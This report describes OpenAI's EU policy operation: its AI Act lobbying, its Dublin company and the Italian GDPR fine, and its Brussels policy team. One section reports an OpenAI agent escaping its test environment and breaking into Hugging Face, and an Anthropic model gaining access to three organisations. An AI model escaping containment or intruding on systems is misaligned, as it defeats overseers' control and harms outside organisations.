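# OpenAI's public-policy operation in Dublin and Brussels

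## OpenAI's first dealings with EU institutions, 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, conducts its European Union public-policy work from Dublin, where it has an office and an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and from Brussels, where a policy team deals with EU officials and legislators. It declares its lobbying in several public registers, including the EU Transparency Register. In May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026), the Commission was looking forward to access to the company's latest model, partly to address security concerns.

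When OpenAI first met EU officials, in 2022, it had no office or policy team in the EU, and it did not found its Irish company until March 2023. It met them because of the AI Act, which EU legislators were then negotiating. Some of the drafts would have put strict requirements on nearly everything OpenAI sold.

### The law and the "high risk" dispute

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text. Each settles its own position first, and then their negotiators work out a compromise with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. A company that dislikes a draft can therefore lobby three institutions at different stages.

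The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its digital department, DG CONNECT, did the drafting. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Both adopted the final law in 2024.

The Commission planned to regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, leave most alone, and regulate "high-risk" uses in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) quotes the test from the white paper, under which officials should ask whether both the sector and the intended use involve significant risks.

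That test works badly for a system with no particular intended use. A customer can use GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, to summarise a report or sift job applications, and OpenAI does not choose which. The duties would fall on OpenAI if legislators called such a system high-risk because some of its uses are, or on the customer who built the finished application if they looked only at that application.

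Schyns (2023) used Council minutes and Commission files to trace the debate over general-purpose AI in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, arguing that the AI Act regulated only high-risk uses. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, disagreed and proposed requirements for such systems. In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted any system with indeterminate uses to count as high-risk, while the conservative ECR group wanted general-purpose systems excluded from the Act unless someone adapted them for a regulated purpose.

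Microsoft argued that a provider cannot meet requirements written for a purpose it does not know. Schyns replied that flaws in the training data are already in the model when a small firm buys it, and that the firm would then carry the legal burden.

### Who met whom

Most public knowledge of the earliest contacts comes from *Exchanges with OpenAI*, a request for documents that Margarida da Silva sent to DG CONNECT through the AskTheEU website on 4 May 2023. She asked for all minutes of meetings with OpenAI and all correspondence. The Commission has 15 working days to answer such a request and can extend that by another 15. DG CONNECT took the extension, citing a large number of documents, then missed the new deadline of 20 June and sent more than a dozen near-identical apologies. In August it told da Silva that a reply was imminent. She appealed on 26 September to the Commission's Secretariat-General,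 which extended its own deadline to 10 November and missed it. After more than six months, she received ten files, two of which appear from their names to be a covering letter and an index.

The names of the other eight suggest a rough timeline. Two are responses to public consultations, including one on the "AI white paper". *The EU approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by a Commission official (Ivanova, 2022), places that consultation just after February 2020, so OpenAI had probably written to the Commission about two years before the first recorded meeting.

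Two files concern a meeting on 13 April 2022. The name of one gives the date as "13.04.24", almost certainly a typing error, since that date is later than da Silva's request and the other file has the right year. The same name identifies the other party to the meeting as "A2", the DG CONNECT unit where Ivanova worked on AI policy.

The meeting of 16 June 2022 is the first whose content is public. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an article for TIME magazine, drew on the Commission's record of it. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels. According to Perrigo, this was the first meeting there, so the April meeting may have taken place by video. The employees asked the Commission to clarify its risk categories and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. They had a new reason to worry, because the French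 text on general-purpose systems that OpenAI later criticised is dated the previous day. A Commission official told Perrigo anonymously that the employees had seemed afraid of overregulation but had not explained what good regulation would look like.

One file concerns a meeting in San Francisco and has no date in its name. The last two, one of which is a meeting request from OpenAI, concern the company's meeting on 31 March 2023 with Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT. According to the record that Perrigo obtained, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and stressed the importance of "learning by operating", its phrase for releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it. It also told officials that it could instruct a model to refuse to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had already found ways around such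 refusals.

Who spoke for OpenAI is harder to establish. Perrigo does not name the three employees involved in June 2022 or the one who spoke in March 2023, and none of the file names identifies anyone from the company. OpenAI had no policy team in the EU, so it probably sent people from outside the EU. The obvious guess is that they came from its San Francisco head office, but this is unconfirmed.

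The contacts seem to have centred on the department that drafted the Act. Da Silva's parallel request to the Commission's justice department, *Exchanges with OpenAI* (2023), returned only one briefing, for Commissioner Didier Reynders's visit to a Bilderberg conference in Washington.

### The September 2022 white paper

Three months after the Brussels visit, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials its seven-page *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The company later told TIME that policymakers had asked for it, which is plausible given what the anonymous official said about June. The published copy has a Commission reference stamp dated 11 May 2023, a week after da Silva's request. Officials may have registered the paper only once outsiders began asking for such documents.

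The paper's main subject was the French text. Under its Article 4c, a provider of a general-purpose system was exempt from the new duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. A second paragraph removed the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed it qualified for the exemption, but objected that the second paragraph would punish companies for studying misuse. Those that did so would find reasons to expect misuse and lose the exemption, while those that ignored the possibility would remain exempt. OpenAI proposed replacing the paragraph with a requirement that providers exclude high-risk uses, periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

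OpenAI's argument was better than the headline in TIME might suggest, and its request was narrower than those of some other companies. Microsoft, for example, told the Council that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. But OpenAI's wording would have left providers to judge their own measures, at least initially. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate".

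OpenAI made three other requests. The first concerned a draft amendment in the Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that readers could mistake for human writing. OpenAI pointed out that the amendment could cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E, and asked legislators to rely instead on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.

OpenAI also wanted providers to be able to change a deployed system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment. A provider that later had reason to think the change had done harm would have to reverse it and go through the assessment before trying again.

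OpenAI also asked for tighter definitions of high-risk use in education and employment. It argued that the category should include systems that decide who gets a job, but not those that help a recruiter write the job description. In education, it wanted the category to include grading students, but not drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit.

### The Parliament and Altman's tour

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the dispute much more prominent. In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings on AI that members of Parliament reported for that month. OpenAI had four of them, as did Google and Microsoft each, and it had seven in the year up to 12 October. These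 are minimum figures, since most members did not have to report their meetings. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, recalled that OpenAI presented ChatGPT's capabilities, assured her that it was doing all it could for safety, and asked for "flexibility".

In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited European capitals during a world tour. He told reporters in London on 24 May that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. AFP's *OpenAI chief accused of 'blackmail' in EU dispute* (2023) reported that the EU accused him of blackmail the next day; the remark had evidently angered Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry. Altman withdrew it on 26 May in a tweet, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, which said that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave".

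OpenAI kept its access to the Commission after the episode. On 31 May the company met members of the private office of Margrethe Vestager, who had presented the AI Act with Breton in 2021. Henning obtained papers on the meeting, including minutes, a briefing and a request from OpenAI to meet Vestager in person (*Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, 2023). Goyal (2023) reports in *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* that within days Altman had also met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who tweeted a photograph of the meeting.

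### How much OpenAI changed

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and TIME published its article six days later. Perrigo found that the new text matched several of OpenAI's requests. The Parliament had dropped wording from earlier drafts that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, along with the amendment on human-seeming text. It had also added an exemption that, Leufer said, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on systems that merely assist a human decision. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Perrigo reported no match for the request on safety updates.

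An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had given an overview of its approach to safety and commented on the draft at the time. The spokesperson said the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools.

The matches are real, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI caused the changes. Larger companies had made the same case earlier and more often. A Google vice-president argued publicly in April 2022 that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules, and in July Google told the Commission in writing that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". By Schyns's count, members of Parliament had recorded 28 meetings on AI with Google and 14 with Microsoft by mid-January 2023, and OpenAI was not in the top ten. In autumn 2022 the United States government also made the case, in a paper that called risk-management duties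 for all general-purpose providers "very burdensome"; Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces part of it. Uber also backed the request on employment, complaining to the Commission that the draft treated every AI system used in employment as high-risk.

The timing also makes it less likely that the white paper had a large effect. Members of Parliament had filed their rival amendments by June 2022, before OpenAI wrote the paper. In December the Council, whose officials had received it, still proposed to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, leaving the details to the Commission. The Benifei–Tudorache proposal came six months after the paper. If OpenAI influenced the Parliament, it more likely did so in the meetings of spring 2023, which left almost no public record.

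Perrigo also called the June document the final text of the law, but it was the Parliament's opening position for the trilogues. It set requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build applications. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these models a separate category.

The 2024 law kept the basic division, so OpenAI avoided the automatic high-risk label it had feared in 2022. A general-purpose system is not high-risk merely because someone could put it to a high-risk use. According to a recital in the ai-act-law.eu edition of the Act, such systems may be used as high-risk systems or built into them, and their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of the high-risk systems concerned. Separate duties apply to the models themselves. Zenner's *The AI Act* cites OpenAI as one of the few providers that Article 55 requires to evaluate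 their most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Even the high-risk label may come back. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. This is close to the old Article 4c, but the test is now the provider's own marketing rather than, as in the French text, its knowledge of misuse. The guidelines will not be binding, and the final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties,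 and those for the listed uses, such as hiring and education, now start on 2 December 2027.

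## The Dublin company and what it does in law

OpenAI registered OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin on 24 March 2023, a week before its meeting with Roberto Viola and while the Parliament was still working on the AI Act. The Irish company matters most in data protection, where it gives OpenAI one lead regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, instead of a separate one in every EU country. It makes little difference under the AI Act. It also handles contracts with customers and is the company named in OpenAI's lobbying entries.

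### Registration, the Italian order and the office

Six days after the registration, on 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The incident behind the order occurred on 20 March, when a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards might also have been visible. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* notes that the registration came only four days after the bug, but says this may be a coincidence and that the court which later heard the case made no finding on intent.

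On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order on nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users their age. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven. The two sides then disagreed about the ninth, a publicity campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data. OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the Garante objected that it had not agreed to either beforehand.

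OpenAI announced its Dublin office on 14 September 2023. It was the company's third, after San Francisco and London, and it started with nine vacancies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings* (2023). In its announcement, OpenAI said it would hire for operations, trust and safety, sales, security engineering and legal work, but did not mention public policy.

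The Irish company probably took over European users in early 2024. On 15 February 2024 the Data Protection Commission told OpenAI that it recognised the company as OpenAI's establishment for the purposes of EU data protection law, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge to the Italian fine. The company's accounts are consistent with this timing. It owed no value added tax at the end of 2023 and €27.0 million a year later, so it very likely began dealing with paying customers during 2024. Neither source gives the day on which it replaced the American company in users' contracts, or became the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data.

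### How the one-stop shop works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. But a company with no EU establishment has no lead regulator, so each national authority can investigate and fine it over the data of people in its own country. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

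It could change that by creating a "main establishment". This is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how to process personal data. If the company has only one establishment in the EU, that is its main establishment. The Rome court put OpenAI Ireland in this category.

The Irish office has to make real decisions about how OpenAI processes personal data, as Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, so a registered address is not enough. This requirement may be why nearly eleven months passed between registration and recognition.

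Once a company has such an establishment, the regulator in that country leads on any processing that substantially affects people in more than one member state, investigating and drafting the decision. The other national authorities send it their files and can object to the draft. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. When Ireland drafted a decision against WhatsApp, eleven authorities objected, and the Board required a much higher fine than Ireland had proposed. The final fine was €225 million, according to PPC Land.

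The other authorities can still handle a case that affects people only in their own country, take provisional measures when the matter is urgent, and act if the lead authority decides not to. The Garante could therefore issue another emergency order against OpenAI, as it did in March 2023, if it could show urgency, but it could not normally fine the company for conduct that affects users across the EU.

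### The Italian fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish recognition, and continued them afterwards. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the American operating company, €15 million. The regulator found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had given users inadequate privacy information and had no system for checking their age. It also penalised OpenAI for not running the publicity campaign and ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

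The Garante sent the Irish regulator its files on the infringements it considered still under way, and kept those it considered finished before 15 February 2024. It argued that the rules in force at the time of the finished infringements should decide which regulator was competent to handle them.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court considered only the first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is not binding but carries weight with courts. Under that opinion, if a company gains a main establishment in the EU during proceedings, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the previous authority has made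 its final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully, but should have handed the whole case over in February 2024.

The court also rejected the division between finished and continuing infringements. Under that division, a judge would have to examine the substance of a case to find out which authority could bring it, and one case might be split among several authorities. Other national regulators had already sent Dublin their files on OpenAI.

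The Court of Rome did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations and writes that the case file "merely changes hands" (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, is much less confident. It argues that a lead authority's competence depends on the company having a recognised establishment, which OpenAI lacked when it launched ChatGPT. On this view, the court ruled out the Garante without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had such an establishment. The article applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek gained a recognised EU establishment a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and all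 the pending ones would be invalid, and perhaps no authority could impose others in their place.

This is a serious objection, and the court did not answer it in its judgment. But under the 2019 opinion, the proceedings continue under the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not finish them. An Irish decision on the 2022–23 conduct or a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would test the point. There is no public sign that the Garante has appealed, and the annulment is the last entry in the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

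### Why Ireland

In September 2023 Sam Altman praised Ireland's workforce and its support for innovation and "responsible business growth", as Silicon Republic reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that Dublin had people who already knew the culture of companies like Meta and Google, and that Ireland was a good place for dealing with Europe on regulation and business development.

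Critics of the Irish system give a less flattering explanation for why American technology companies settle in Ireland. PPC Land mentions the country's corporate tax regime and argues that the one-stop shop rewards companies for choosing a country whose regulator is overloaded or slow. In January 2025 an EU court found that the Data Protection Commission had unlawfully refused to investigate a 2018 complaint about Meta. The privacy group noyb says the commission has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies.

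Ireland's enforcement record is mixed, though. By July 2024 it had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines, more than any other country, and much of the uncollected money is tied up in appeals. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI chose Ireland because it expected gentle treatment. Kwon's remark does show that regulation was part of the attraction, and a single lead regulator, even a strict one, is a large advantage for a company facing investigations in several countries.

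Kwon made three other statements to Reuters in 2023, some of which have proved more accurate than others. The first was that Dublin would not be OpenAI's European headquarters. By November 2025 OpenAI (2025) was calling it "our European HQ". In October 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the headquarters had opened three years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's statement.

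Kwon also said that no executive would run the office, "at least not yet". It is unclear whether that has changed. The Irish company's 2024 accounts list four directors, who have legal duties to the company but need not manage the office. Kwon himself announced OpenAI's Irish initiative in 2025, and Friar spoke for the company about the expansion in 2026.

The third statement, as Reuters reported it, was that tax had played no role because OpenAI was not profitable. Silicon Republic reported instead that OpenAI was "a non-profit", which is a different claim and was misleading even then. Since 2019 OpenAI had raised money through a capped-profit company controlled by its non-profit parent, and in October 2025 it reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Reuters version is accurate but not very persuasive, since a company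 that expects to make profits later has reason to care where it will pay tax on them. The Irish accounts are better evidence of whether tax played a role.

### What the 2024 accounts show

OpenAI Ireland employed an average of 17 people in 2024, up from 3 in 2023, according to its *Abridged Financial Statements*. Eight worked in administration. The company had issued a single share, worth €1. It ended the year with assets of about €129 million, nearly all of it money that other OpenAI companies owed it.

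These figures reflect how the company earns its income. Its parent reimburses its costs and adds a margin, an arrangement known as "cost-plus". In contracts with customers, it acts as an agent, which in accounting means that it arranges a sale for another company and records only its own share as revenue. A customer can therefore contract with the Irish company while most of the payment belongs to another part of the group.

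At the end of 2024, other companies in the OpenAI group owed OpenAI Ireland €127.2 million, and it owed them €100.9 million. The difference of €26.3 million is close to the €27.0 million that OpenAI Ireland owed in value added tax. The most likely explanation is that the other companies collected customers' payments, so they owed OpenAI Ireland the full amount, including tax, and it owed them the price of the service. The accounts do not break down the balances, so this is an inference.

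The €127 million is therefore a poor measure of the size of the Dublin operation, because it is the amount outstanding on one day, not a year's sales or a budget for Dublin. The abridged accounts omit the income statement, but the company's retained profit rose by only about €405,000 during the year. This supports Kwon's position on tax, at least for 2024, because OpenAI was not using the Irish company to book large European profits. Under this arrangement, the American parent ultimately pays for the Irish company's staff, including any who work on policy.

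### From 17 staff to a planned 450 new jobs

The Dublin office has grown quickly since then. OpenAI had more than 50 employees there in November 2025, in governance, privacy engineering, safety, sales and legal work, and more than 120 in Ireland by October 2026. In July 2026 it announced 250 new jobs and leased 88,000 square feet at the Tropical Fruit Warehouse in Dublin's Docklands, which it planned to occupy from December. On 12 October it announced another 200 jobs, including roles for privacy engineers, sales staff and engineers who work directly with customers.

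Stan reports that OpenAI is also building an "applied AI lab" in Dublin, its second after Singapore. Its engineers will help customers build products on OpenAI's existing models, and the lab will not do research, despite its name. OpenAI has promised about 300 million Singapore dollars for the Singapore lab but has given no figure for Dublin.

The expansion has brought OpenAI closer to the Irish government. In November 2025 it launched OpenAI for Ireland, a programme for small businesses and young founders. Jack Chambers, the minister responsible for digitalisation, attended the announcement. OpenAI and the enterprise department planned an "SME Booster" training scheme for 2026. OpenAI also agreed to work with the start-up centre Dogpatch Labs and to fund Patch, a programme for founders aged 16 to 21, for three years. It said it would keep working with the government on Ireland's national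 AI strategy and on preparations for an AI summit during Ireland's presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026.

While a country holds the Council presidency, its ministers and officials chair most of the Council's negotiations on EU laws. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland to recuse itself from digital legislation because the state collects so much corporate tax from the companies affected. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, linked OpenAI's October announcement to the presidency and the summit, which opened in Dublin two days later.

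### Where the Commission takes over

At that summit Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission was looking into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

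OpenAI's Irish company gives it no special position under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, because the Act has no equivalent of the one-stop shop for them. The Commission supervises these models itself, through the AI Office, wherever the provider is based. The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

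On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

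The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be easier to make if the Commission could connect the escapes to models OpenAI was selling in the EU.

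The Commission has also become ChatGPT's main supervisor under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU face the law's strictest rules. By October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million users for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). It was legally unclear whether a service that writes an answer instead of returning a list of links is a search engine. *Searching for Answers* argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users.

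The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users by then. According to Search Engine Journal, the designation covers ChatGPT itself, not just a separate search product. OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The deadline falls around the turn of the year.

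Only the Commission can enforce those additional duties. It shares enforcement of the Act's general duties, such as those on transparency and complaints, with the regulator in the country where the provider is established. In Ireland, that is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which can act on a suspected breach unless the Commission has opened proceedings over it.

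## The Brussels policy team and its place in OpenAI's global affairs division

OpenAI began building a European policy team in mid-2023, around the time the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. The team belongs to global affairs, the division under Chris Lehane that deals with governments and public policy worldwide. Most public information about its members comes from conference programmes, interviews and job advertisements, so some of the dates below are approximate.

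### The European hires

Sandro Gianella came from the payments company Stripe to lead the team. He had set up Stripe's public-policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and had earlier held policy jobs at Google. By June 2025 his title was Head of Europe and Middle East Policy and Partnerships, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 HL Session III* (2025), a speaker list for a United Nations conference. AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*, a profile for a Berlin conference on AI, also lists Central Asia as part of his region.

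By spring 2024 Olga Nowicka was working in Brussels as OpenAI's EU Policy and Partnerships Lead. She had previously worked at companies including Microsoft and the business-software firm Workday, according to ZEW's *Bio of Olga Nowicka*. Her role predated OpenAI's Brussels office by months. Sifted's *OpenAI confirms new office in Paris* (2024) reported that on 9 October 2024 the company announced offices in Brussels, Paris, Singapore and New York, and said all four would open that year. The exact opening date of the Brussels office is unclear, but it probably opened after the one in Paris. *OpenAI Sets Foot in Paris Region*, an interview by the investment-promotion body Choose Paris Region, describes Paris as OpenAI's first office in continental Europe.

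The interview was with Julie Lavet, Head of EU Member States Relations and Partnerships, who also led the French office. It is undated, but Lavet's figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users puts it around mid-2025. By then Martin Signoux had also joined as AI Policy Lead for Europe. AIDAQ's *Martin Signoux* lists him for a panel on the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models. Gianella was on the programme for the same panel.

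In 2026 OpenAI appointed Tom Duff Gordon as Vice President and Head of EMEA Policy, according to People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy*. His region covers nearly all of Gianella's, so Gianella's role has evidently changed, but it is unclear what Gianella does now.

Duff Gordon is the most senior person with known responsibility for EU policy, but he also covers the United Kingdom, the Middle East and Africa. The EU Policy and Partnerships Lead in Brussels handles the EU institutions from day to day. That post still existed in 2026, but there is no confirmation that Nowicka still holds it.

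### How the team divides its work

OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *EU Policy & Partnerships Manager* gives the best description of the work in Brussels. The manager helps decide OpenAI's position on the EU issues it cares most about, runs campaigns, prepares the company's leaders for meetings with EU officials, and sometimes represents OpenAI in public or in private. The manager also maintains relationships with policymakers, regulators, campaign groups, industry associations and researchers.

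OpenAI wanted someone who already had a network among these people and could review draft legal text, develop positions and support negotiations. It set no minimum years of experience. Applicants had to speak and write excellent English, while other EU languages were "a plus". The manager works in the Brussels office three days a week and reports to the EU Policy and Partnerships Lead.

In an older, undated advertisement for the lead's job, *EU Policy and Partnerships Lead*, OpenAI emphasised coalition-building and relations with international civil society groups, and called technical expertise in AI development "a significant plus". For the manager's job, it dropped the technical expertise and added campaigns, white papers and work on legislative drafts. Some of this may reflect the difference in rank. But it also fits the change in the AI Act, which by 2026 had become a matter of codes,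 guidelines and amendments, and a company needs people who can work on their wording.

Lavet's role covered national governments, which shape EU laws through the Council, as France did with its 2022 text on general-purpose systems. But she described the job mainly as helping institutions benefit from OpenAI's technology. Her examples included a project that lets visitors to Versailles talk to the statues in the gardens, and a non-commercial arrangement that lets researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, use one of OpenAI's models. She said the Paris office would also contribute to "regulatory dialogue", so a French official might discuss a partnership and a draft law with the same person.

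OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments, works with the same capitals. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 to help governments with data centres, skills and support for start-ups. George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer who joined OpenAI in December 2025, leads the programme, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. In its *EU Economic Blueprint* (January 2026), OpenAI listed work with Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland and Slovakia, and promised to bring in more governments that year under the name "OpenAI for Europe". It is unclear how Osborne's staff and the policy team share this work.

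### From Brussels to San Francisco

The reporting lines below come from job advertisements and press reports, except those marked as inferred.

| Post | Holder in late 2026 | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| EU Policy and Partnerships Manager, Brussels | Advertised in 2026 | EU Policy and Partnerships Lead |
| EU Policy and Partnerships Lead, Brussels | Unconfirmed | Tom Duff Gordon (inferred) |
| Head of EU Member States Relations and Partnerships | Julie Lavet in 2025, unconfirmed since | Tom Duff Gordon (inferred) |
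| Vice President and Head of EMEA Policy | Tom Duff Gordon | Chris Lehane (inferred) |
| Head of OpenAI for Countries | George Osborne | Unconfirmed |
| Managing Director for EMEA, Paris | Emmanuel Marill | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer |
| Head of global affairs | Chris Lehane | Unconfirmed |

The Brussels lead probably reports to Duff Gordon, who probably works in global affairs under Lehane. In the older advertisement, the Brussels lead reported to the Head of European Policy and Partnerships, and Duff Gordon now holds the equivalent post. OpenAI placed both Brussels jobs in global affairs, which Lehane runs. Osborne's position is less clear. His programme deals with governments, which suggests that it belongs in global affairs, but he could equally report to someone else at the top of the company.

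Global affairs has, or recently had, at least one other regional policy chief. Sanghyun Lee, who covered Asia-Pacific from Singapore, was leaving after six months, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). The division was still growing in the United States, where it hired three people in September to work on state policy, according to Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026).

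Marill runs the business side of the region. He joined from Airbnb in April 2026 as OpenAI's first managing director for EMEA and reports to Kwon, according to the trade magazine Marketing Edge. The people who sell to European customers and those who lobby European institutions therefore have formally separate chains of command, though Lavet's double role in Paris suggests the separation is less strict in practice.

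OpenAI's leadership changed again in November 2026, when the company hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer. She starts in early December and reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. She takes over communications, which Lehane had run on an interim basis since January, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. Lehane keeps global affairs, but Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* that Hazelbaker's job also includes "partnerships", a word that appears in the title of nearly every European policy post. OpenAI may mean brand partnerships, in which case little changes for Brussels.

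### The Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models have further duties on safety and security. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, except for the training-data summary, which has a separate Commission template. In *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide for customers, OpenAI said that the codes would probably settle many of the law's details. In September 2024 it also signed the core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme under which companies prepare for the Act by, for example, training staff and listing any high-risk systems.

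Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies and civil society groups. OpenAI says it took part, but its statements on the Code do not say which changes it wanted, so its influence on the text is hard to judge. It also says its existing safety practices helped to inform "a workable Code". These practices include publishing a report on each major model and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. If the Code largely requires what OpenAI already did, the company would have had to change little to sign it. Such an overlap could mean that OpenAI lobbied well or that the experts started from existing industry practice, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

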